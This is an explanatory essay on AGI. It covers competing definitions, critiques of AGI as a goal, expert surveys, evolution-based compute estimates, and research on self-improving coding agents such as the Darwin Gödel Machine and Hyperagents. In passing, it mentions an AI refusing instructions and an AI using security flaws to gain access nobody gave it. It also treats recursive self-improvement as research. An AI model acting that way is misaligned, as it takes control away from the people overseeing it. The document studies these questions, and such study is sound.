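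Legg and Hutter measure intelligence by how well an agent achieves its goals, whatever they are. By that measure, a machine could be extremely intelligent even if its only goal were to make as many paperclips as possible, an example from Bostrom. *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that intelligence could also include judging which goals are worth pursuing. A machine intelligent in this sense might refuse an instruction, so the choice of definition affects how much control people would have.

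Even a shared scale can bias people towards one future over another. Critics of the self-driving levels that inspired *Levels of AGI* argued that the scale was meant only to simplify communication but had made automation look like the natural future of transport, when a city might prefer more buses.

The three authors don't consider such values a flaw, but they want people to state them openly and choose them more democratically. They are right that every definition involves choices, though this doesn't make the results a matter of opinion. Two people can disagree about whether an AGI should be able to make coffee and still agree on whether a particular robot can.

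### Where the goal came from

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) trace the goal of building AGI to a group of overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, hope to overcome the limits of human biology through technology, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that the promise of utopia encourages people to build systems that nobody can properly test. Globaia's outline of their argument repeats Goertzel's 2010 prediction of "spacetime engineering and scientific 'future magic'".

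There is good evidence that these circles influenced the companies. Heaven (2025) writes in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review) that Yudkowsky reportedly introduced the investor Peter Thiel to DeepMind's founders. Thiel became one of the company's first big investors and later helped to set up OpenAI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI". According to a review in Lawfare, a book by Adam Becker similarly describes Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the novelist Vernor Vinge as sharing a loose vision of AI and limitless expansion into space.

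However, a goal can have strange origins and still be worth pursuing. The origins of AGI were also more varied than this account suggests. The Dartmouth researchers wanted to study language and problem solving, and Gubrud was arguing for arms control. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn in *Unsocial Intelligence* that sceptics such as Gebru and Torres risk treating ideas of AGI as more uniform than they are. A better argument is that nobody can test an all-purpose system properly, and it doesn't depend on who first wanted to build one.

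### A promise that can excuse anything

Hanna and Bender think that companies benefit from the vagueness of "AGI". A company that promises endless abundance can collect investment and public money now while avoiding questions about the downsides. They call AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract, because its promoters would set aside other scientific and social work to pursue it. Their clearest example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed concerns about AI's carbon emissions by arguing that AGI would solve climate change.

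AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* uses the same example and calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". People who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to explain how they would work, but promoters of AGI can say that the AGI will work that out. Schmidt's reasoning is poor because the emissions are happening now and the solution is hypothetical. The institute also points out that climate policy needs political will, international cooperation and help for people who lose their homes, none of which is simply a matter of intelligence.

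Some of the other evidence is weaker. Hanna and Bender cite the governor of California, who suggested that AI could help with traffic and homelessness, but he was talking about AI in general. The AI Now Institute recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, a failed program on which the US government spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, hoping for broad advances in AI and worried about competition from Japan. But the program predates the term "AGI", so governments can evidently overspend on a vague promise without it.

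The AI Now Institute says that warnings of catastrophe also help companies by making their products seem all-powerful. A report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, questions whether companies gain from a story in which their technology ends humanity (AAAI, 2025). Such a story may impress investors, but it also gives governments a reason to intervene.

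### What would change if AGI arrived?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that reaching AGI would change very little. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The scientists of the Manhattan Project could see immediately whether their bomb worked, and its use soon changed world politics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no particular level of ability stands out as AGI, and that reaching it would have no immediate effect.

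Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that a technology affects the economy only as people adopt it. Businesses have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to change laws. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. The dependence on adoption also means that OpenAI's charter definition describes the state of the world as well as a machine, since society may forbid an AI to do work it can do. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect.

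Their account fits the events of September 2026 well. Brockman's remark about AGI did not even change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. But their prediction of a decades-long delay is based on a few earlier technologies, none of which could help a business reorganise itself. A sufficiently capable AI might shorten the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, the ability to solve tasks, from power, the ability to change the world. They argue that people can keep AI under control by limiting its power, however capable it is. The distinction is useful but less clear-cut than they suggest, because an AI that is very good at finding security flaws could gain access that nobody gave it. They acknowledge that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves the process that improves it, and they want early warning systems for it. They point out that AGI and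 recursive self-improvement could each exist without the other, so a warning system should look for recursive self-improvement itself.

The essay is a good argument against planning around the day AGI arrives, but a much weaker one against working towards more general systems. Researchers can try to make systems more general without expecting anything special to happen when one first counts as AGI.

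### Is AGI like a conspiracy theory?

Heaven compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He writes that both start on the fringe, survive failed predictions, promise salvation and divide people into insiders who see the truth and outsiders who do not. When GPT-5 disappointed many enthusiasts in 2025, he writes, they expected AGI a little later. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told him about an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others generally decided every death was a suicide.

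Heaven concedes that AGI is not "exactly" a conspiracy, and the comparison is weak in several places. Conspiracy theories usually allege a secret plot, but AI companies announce their ambitions at press briefings. A sensible forecaster should push back the expected date of AGI after a disappointing model, whereas the Arizona community explained away each death to keep its belief unchanged.

Shannon Vallor, a technology ethicist at the University of Edinburgh, told Heaven that "we really don't have any evidence" that AGI is coming. That claim is harder to maintain after 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score without a special harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. This doesn't prove that AGI is near, but believers in a conspiracy theory rarely have comparable evidence.

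The comparison is fairer when applied to the vaguest predictions, because no result can refute a forecast that has neither a definition of AGI nor a date. The bet between Marcus and Brundage does not have this problem.

### What the goal has achieved

People who defend AGI as a goal can point out that it revived questions most researchers had dropped. Legg told Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", and that he had thought of it more as a field of study than as a thing to build. A field of study doesn't need an end goal if it has good questions. AGI researchers asked how a machine could learn unfamiliar tasks and carry knowledge from one to another. Chollet's grid puzzles came from such questions and set a very specific target. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that the puzzles became one more benchmark to chase. This did happen to some extent,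 and the ARC Prize Foundation responded by designing a new kind of test.

Companies have also built general systems, and at least some of those companies had set out to make AGI. Henry Kautz, a computer scientist who led one chapter of AAAI's report, said in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that "general AI started to work" quite suddenly by historical standards. *Position* quotes a 2022 prediction by DeepMind researchers that more data, more computing power and larger models would produce an agent that could do many tasks and learn others with little extra data. Later models have largely matched this prediction.

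This is decent evidence that aiming at generality helps, but narrower work deserves some of the credit. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, mainly for translation. Nobody can know what the same money would have produced in the 2010s if it had funded a different goal.

A loose term can also bring people together to discuss a danger before they agree on its exact cause. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) came out of a meeting of experts from universities, industry and government on the risks of combining AI with biology. For the 2023 survey *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, researchers asked 92 experts what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. On average, they agreed with each of the 50 proposed statements, and 98% wanted the labs to assess risks before releasing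 a model, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit it. They could answer without a definition of AGI, presumably because they knew roughly which companies the term "AGI labs" covered. People who answer a survey about AGI safety probably care about it already, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

These achievements give some researchers good reason to pursue AGI, but they don't justify judging the whole field by its progress toward that goal. A better weather forecast is useful even if the program that produces it can do nothing else. A team that does pursue AGI still has to specify which abilities it wants the system to have.

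### What AI researchers said in 2025

AAAI also asked its community about AGI. A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the accompanying survey. Of the respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, about 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. They could choose which topics to answer, and while slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. Gizmodo and TechSpot report the survey's best-known result about AGI as if all 475 people had answered that question, but probably fewer did.

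*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. These priorities are compatible, because a laboratory can pursue AGI and insist on acceptable risks. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. Technical progress cannot show that these preferences were wrong.

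The survey found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The AI Now Institute reports that 84% considered neural networks alone insufficient. In addition, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

Expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive can change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two surveys in which AI researchers estimated when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

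The answer about symbolic methods is hard to check because language models can now write and run ordinary programs, which follow explicit rules, and there is no agreed way to calculate what percentage of the reasoning is symbolic when they do.

The answer about scaling is also hard to call right or wrong. Astra's developers used enormous computing power, but they also trained it to reason and gave it ways to preserve its work, so the 76% could say that scaling alone was not enough. The specific weaknesses that the panel identified are easier to check. They include long-term planning, continuous learning and lasting memory of events, according to The Decoder. Planning has improved a great deal, judging by Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, but continuous learning has improved much less, since Astra does not build up a method from one game to the next.

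## Does biological evolution show that artificial evolution can reach AGI?

Most of the researchers who answered AAAI's question about scaling doubted that it would produce AGI. Evolution is an obvious alternative, because it has already produced human intelligence. The argument for copying it on computers goes roughly like this:

1. A blind process, biological evolution, produced human intelligence.
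2. People can run a similar process on computers, and can use foresight to make it more efficient.
3. Therefore, artificial evolution can produce general intelligence.

The first premise is well established, but the conclusion also requires that evolution did not need extraordinary luck and that people can afford enough computing power to repeat what it did.

### From flying to thinking

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in 1976. Evolution had produced intelligence in several kinds of animal, and Moravec thought this should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared it to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavy objects could fly long before engineers built an aeroplane.

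The philosopher David Chalmers later set the argument out in premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that evolution produced human-level intelligence without using intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster, within centuries. He listed several possible objections, including that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. He still thought the argument made a reasonable initial case.

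Chalmers argued that human-level AI could be reached by one method or another. He listed artificial evolution as one possible route alongside brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming, and thought only direct programming was unlikely to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore split the argument into two versions, both of which assume that human intelligence was not a fluke. The first treats evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not terribly hard, so engineers will probably solve it. This requires an independent reason to trust the engineers, and anyone who trusts them enough has little need for the evidence from evolution. The second is to run evolution itself on fast computers, which requires an estimate of how much computation that would take.

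### Was it luck?

Our own existence may be very weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

How weak this evidence is depends on an unsettled question in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Knowing this, you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The question is how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

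Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as though you were a random draw from all the people who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. Being in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives it a probability of 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it starts with a 100-to-1 advantage, which your room number exactly cancels, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

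The two rules disagree even more about evolution. Under the first, the fact that intelligence evolved on our planet is no evidence of how easily it evolves, because all evolved intelligent beings would find the same on theirs. Under the second, the odds that intelligence evolves easily rise by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because easy evolution produces so many more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who followed this rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was not hard.

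The second rule produces this much confidence without any evidence from animals. Oddly, it also requires anyone who gives any initial probability above zero to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain that there are. Readers who reject the rule can still learn something from biology, because the selection effect covers only what intelligent observers needed in their own ancestry, which does not include octopuses.

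The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example of this repeated, independent development, which biologists call convergent evolution. If complex learning had required an extremely unlikely event, we would not expect to find it in several separate branches of the tree of life.

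Shulman and Bostrom give three reasons for caution. An octopus may think in a way that could never develop into human-level intelligence, just as improving a chess program does not turn it into a scientist. These animals also inherited neurons, and perhaps some obscure genetic advantage, from a common ancestor, so the unlikely step may have happened before their lineages split. Finally, no other animal has reached the human level, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because the first species to get there tends to take over the niche and exterminate its rivals, as people did.

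Timing provides more evidence. Earth has probably used about 80% of the period in which it can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence must usually take far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. If it usually evolved quickly, we would expect to have appeared earlier, and it would be a coincidence if it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable. On this view, Earth is one of the few planets where intelligence evolved in time.

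But the same timing limits how many lucky steps there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson compared evolution to a person who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, where some locks would normally take days. The few people who succeed spend about the same time, on average, on each hard lock, and have about that much time left over. With hundreds of hard locks, nearly everyone who succeeded would do so in the last minute. In the simplest model, if all n hard steps are finished within the available time, the chance that they are finished in the first 80% of it is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred.

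The model limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still fit the dates. But if that step was the origin of life, AI developers can skip it. The remaining worry is that the evolution of brains depended on a lucky step, perhaps in the first neurons or between crow-level and human intelligence. The biological evidence makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

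### What a rerun would cost

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost in a 2020 report on when advanced AI might arrive. The unit is a floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Cotra assumed that a rerun would have to match all the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons:

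| Quantity | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Animals alive at any one time | 10²¹ |
| Operations per second in each nervous system | 10⁴ |
| Operations per second in all of them | 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ |
| Seconds since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago | 10¹⁶ |
| Total operations | 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ |

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a very small worm. Seven billion human brains, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, would do about as much computing as all the nematodes, but humans have existed for only a tiny fraction of the period.

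The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run. At Cotra's rate, the world's animals would perform that many operations in 50 seconds, and rerunning evolution in full would take 200 trillion times as many. Developers often keep their figures private, so someone may have trained a bigger model, but even a run of 10²⁸ operations would be ten trillion times too small. Some of the best models took less computation to train than Grok 4. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations.

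Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, training runs would reach 10⁴¹ in roughly 20 years, but the pace cannot last that long. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, or 1,000 times more powerful in 20 years. Developers would have to spend 200 billion times more to make up the rest. If a run costs $100 million now, the final one would cost $20 quintillion, more than 100,000 times what the world produces in a year.

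Shulman and Bostrom based their own estimate on the number of neurons in the world's animals. They calculated that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how closely the computer imitated each neuron. The lower figure looks like a mistake. They start with 10²⁵ neurons, and their simplest model needs about one operation per second for each, so running it at a billion times normal speed would take 10³⁴ operations per second. Over a year, that comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, which is close to Cotra's figure. The most detailed models would need ten billion times as many.

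Both estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, points out that a program learning Go must track the board as well as run its neural network. Likewise, predicting what a worm's neurons will do requires simulating what the worm senses. Sempere does not know how much computation this adds, and gives examples ranging from the video game Minecraft, which needs about 500 billion operations per second, to a £1.2 billion supercomputer built for modelling the atmosphere.

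Both examples take little computation by the standards of this calculation. Even the supercomputer's 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second are less than a hundred-millionth of what Cotra assigns to the animals. The total computation for the environment depends on how detailed each animal's world must be and how much of it the animals can share. If each of the 10²¹ animals had its own Minecraft world, the worlds would take 50 million times as much computation as the nervous systems. Using robots in the real world would avoid the simulation, but they would have to operate in real time, so the experiment could take millions of years.

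There are also good reasons to think that artificial evolution could take much less computation than simulating all of biological evolution. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep occurring. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before the benefits of learning outweigh the energy its brain uses. An engineer could select directly for reasoning, use smaller populations, and set a series of gradually harder tests in a simple artificial world.

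Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether such savings would amount to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra's total would have to fall by a little over 14 to match the computation used to train Grok 4. A saving of 5 would leave the rerun far out of reach. A saving of 25 would reduce it to 10¹⁶ operations, which a good home computer can do in minutes, but somebody would first have to discover how to achieve that saving. The estimate therefore shows that copying nature faithfully is impractical, but it cannot settle whether artificial evolution could be made practical. That leaves the second premise dependent almost entirely on foresight.

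### Clune's shortcuts

The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed a way to use that foresight in a 2019 paper on "AI-generating algorithms". He contrasted it with what he called the manual approach, in which researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine one by one and then try to combine them. Clune expected that finding all the parts would be very difficult and combining them even harder. He also argued that learned solutions have tended to replace hand-designed ones in machine learning once there was enough data and computing power. His alternative would automate the search for intelligence, and it has three parts.

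The first is to learn the architecture, meaning how many artificial neurons a network has and how they connect. The second is to learn the learning algorithm, the rule by which the network changes with experience. Evolution did both, since it produced brains that can learn things no ancestor encountered. The third is to generate the environments in which the system learns. A fixed set of tasks eventually becomes too easy, and the system learns nothing from tasks that are far too hard, so the program has to keep generating new ones of about the right difficulty.

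Clune and several colleagues tried the third part in a system called POET. It generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, kept the ones that were neither too easy nor too hard, and sometimes moved a walker from one course to another. This let some walkers master courses that they could not learn by practising on those courses alone, which is decent evidence that detours can help. But POET could vary only features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, so the most it could produce was a very good walker. An environment that rewards general intelligence is much harder to design, and Cotra's estimate leaves out the resources this would take.

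Clune used evolution as proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence, but his plan does not require imitating evolution. Any of the plan's three parts could use other learning methods. Clune later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and does use evolutionary search.

### What counts as open-ended?

Biological evolution has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years, whereas most evolutionary programs improve for a while and then stop. Researchers call this capacity to keep going open-endedness. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind defined it formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). Under their definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable to that observer. An artifact can be anything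 the system makes, such as a design, a proof or a way of playing a game.

The observer studies the first t artifacts and then tries to predict a later one, artifact T. The size of the observer's error is ℓ(t, T), and its expected value is E.

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later artifact T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops studying, the artifacts eventually become harder to predict.
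- Learnability: for any T, and any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Studying more of the sequence makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

With made-up numbers, the expected errors might look like this:

| Artifacts studied | Error on number 10 | Error on number 20 | Error on number 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| First 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The errors grow from left to right, so the sequence is novel, and shrink from top to bottom, so it is learnable. A ticking clock is not novel because it never becomes harder to predict. Television static is not learnable because hours of watching do not help anyone guess the next frame.

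Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of a narrow open-ended system. It found moves that surprised experts, who then learned from them. Open-endedness is therefore not enough for generality, but Hughes and colleagues claim that superhuman AI requires it. Their argument is roughly that a system that goes beyond human knowledge has to produce things that are new to people, and people can benefit from these only if they can learn from them.

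The first half of this is persuasive if superhuman AI means a system that keeps making discoveries. The second half is more doubtful, because a machine might design medicines that worked every time by a method no human could ever learn to predict. It would be superhuman at designing medicines but fail the definition for a human observer. The claim also concerns superhuman AI, and a system that only matched people at most tasks might never produce anything new to them. The definition doesn't mention mutation or selection, and Hughes and colleagues discuss evolutionary algorithms as one of several routes to open-endedness.

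### Possible is not the same as best

Moravec's comparison with flight is a good argument that machine intelligence is possible, but a poor one for using evolution to create it. Engineers learned from birds that flight was possible, but they designed aeroplanes with fixed wings and propellers rather than breeding them.

Most AI developers have likewise found a more efficient method than evolution for training neural networks. Evolutionary search gets little more than a single score from each trial. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates how a small change to each of the network's settings would affect its error, then adjusts them all at once. This is an enormous advantage for a network with billions of settings. Gradient descent also seems to have produced some of what Clune wanted from a separate search. GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game without any change to its network,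 which is a modest form of learning to learn, though it does not carry its methods over to the next game.

The success of such models has made Cotra's evolutionary figure look far too high as a forecast of the compute AGI will require. Cotra gave it a weight of only 10% and put most of the weight on methods that need less compute. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which praises the report for foreseeing the benefits of scale, says that the report's central date for AGI, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The comparison with evolution makes today's methods look slightly better than they are, because language models learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, while evolution had to develop intelligence from nothing.

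Evolutionary search is still useful where gradient descent does not work. Gradient descent needs a measure of error that changes smoothly as the settings change. Computer programs often lack one, since changing a single character can stop a program from running. Evolutionary search needs only a way to score the finished program. It can also start from working code written by people or a language model, so it does not have to repeat the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that Cotra's estimate counts.

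## How far have AI systems that evolve and rewrite themselves come?

Part of an AI agent is an ordinary computer program that gives a language model its instructions and carries out the actions the model chooses. Evolutionary search can improve this program like any other, and an agent that writes code can edit its own code. Many researchers hope this will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system is better than the last at producing the next.

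### Proof before change

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) gave the idea its strictest form in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a machine that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and can start as any standard learning program. The other generates possible rewrites of the machine's code and searches for proofs that they would help. When it finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

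"Help" has an exact meaning here. The designers give the machine a utility function u, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. A rewrite goes ahead only if the machine can prove that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the current code and go on searching)

The right-hand side accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find by waiting. A proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for another, which is why Schmidhuber calls such rewrites globally optimal. The machine only has to prove which side is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher will save far more time over a long lifetime than the edit takes.

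Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to handle arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine has to ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove and, when time is limited, those whose proofs take too long to find.

The bigger practical problem is that proofs need axioms, and these must describe the machine's hardware, its code, its rewards and the possible behaviour of its surroundings. If a programmer gives a coding agent a new tool for running tests, the effect depends on the model's training and the task, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*). Nobody has axioms that can be used to deduce how a language model will react to a new tool. A better theorem prover would not solve this, because it would still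 need true axioms.

Schmidhuber was not worried about unprovable improvements, since he thought people could not do much about them either. But people routinely improve software without proving anything, by making a change, testing it, and keeping it if the results are better.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with this kind of testing. Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, was one of its inventors. Its archive, a growing collection of coding agents, begins with a single simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays whole files or overwrites them. The system then repeats five steps:

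1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent, using a language model of its own, edits its code to make that improvement. The result is a new agent, the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
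5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The choice of parent is partly random. Each agent gets a weight, which determines its chance of selection:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + number of working children)

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours those that have few children so far. With three made-up agents, the chances would be:

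| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent is not the most likely choice here, because the system has already explored four variations on it. Even the worst agent has some chance of being chosen, since it may contain an idea that will prove useful later. This happened in the main experiment, where two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

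The process is Darwinian in its variation, selection and inheritance, but a language model generates the mutations as remedies for failures described to it. This provides much of the foresight that biological evolution lacks.

### What it achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, the share that the best agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

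The useful edits were sensible and fairly ordinary. Later agents could view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task, used a language model to pick the best, and used earlier attempts to inform new ones. On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, a human-designed open-source agent using the same language model scored 51.0%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had therefore roughly matched good human engineering without anyone telling it which features to add.

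To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

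The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement. In that version, the agents improved but the editor did not, and the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, at less than half the cost. Letting improved agents do the editing added the remaining 11 and 10 points, which is substantial, but most of the gain came from ordinary search. Removing the archive hurt performance much more, because one bad edit could then hold back everything that followed.

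The Polyglot scores in the table are also somewhat inflated. The system used those 50 tasks to choose among its agents, and the highest of dozens of scores reflects some luck as well as skill. The best agent scored 38.0% on those tasks but 30.7% on the whole benchmark.

### Do the improvements carry over?

An agent might improve only because its code suits one language model or one set of tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the best agents with different models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%.

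The results on Polyglot were much less impressive. The system had evolved its Polyglot agent to work with o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, the evolved agent scored 33.3%, compared with 32.0% for the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 36.8%, compared with 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but a gain of about one point hardly justifies a long search.

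Judging by the same figures, the choice of model appears to have mattered more than the edits. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unimproved agent raised its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of editing had produced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did the editing in the Polyglot experiment, so "self-improvement" is a loose description of a stronger model improving the software around a weaker one.

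Transfer between tasks was better. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the system had never tested its ancestors on that benchmark. The agent evolved on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%. A version evolved only on Python exercises also did about as well in other programming languages as one evolved on all of them.

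### What stayed the same

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the software around its language models, not the models themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, distinguishes between these two kinds of change. It calls the surrounding software the scaffold, though many others call it the harness. Changes to the harness are quicker to make and easier to undo, while changes to a model's weights, its adjustable numerical settings, take longer but can help with many tasks at once.

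People also chose the benchmarks, and the system could not alter the tests, the rule for choosing parents or the instructions it gave o1. Zhang and colleagues call the process self-improvement because, they argue, editing an agent is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. This is plausible but not guaranteed. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine addresses the mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement by judging each agent on how well its descendants do.

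Other researchers have changed the editing step. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit responds to one agent's failure on one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) instead compares how several related agents handled the same task, to find out which inherited features caused their results to differ.

### Hyperagents

Learning to program better can help an agent improve its own code, but learning to write better poems does not. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), first released in March 2026 and revised in November, therefore makes the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The system keeps the archive but no longer has fixed instructions about what to improve.

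Zhang and her co-authors tried this in four fields, and ran each version of the system five times:

| Field | Task | Starting agent | Best hyperagent (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Solve Polyglot exercises | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Paper review | Predict whether a conference accepted an AI paper | 0% | 71.0% |
| Robotics | Write a reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot | 0.060 | 0.372 |
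| Mathematics grading | Give the same mark as a human expert | 0% | 61.0% |

The zeros are misleading. Zhang and colleagues explain that the starting agent failed at paper review because its answers were not in the required format, although the underlying model had some ability to judge papers. Random guessing would be right about half the time. An existing reviewing agent designed by people, which scored 63.0%, is a more useful comparison.

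In the robotics task, agents had to write reward functions that taught a robot to walk forward during the search, and then, in the final test, to raise its body as high as possible. An obvious reward function gets the robot to stand tall, but jumping takes it higher, and the hyperagents' reward functions almost always led it to jump. These functions scored slightly better than one that used the height measure directly, which got 0.348.

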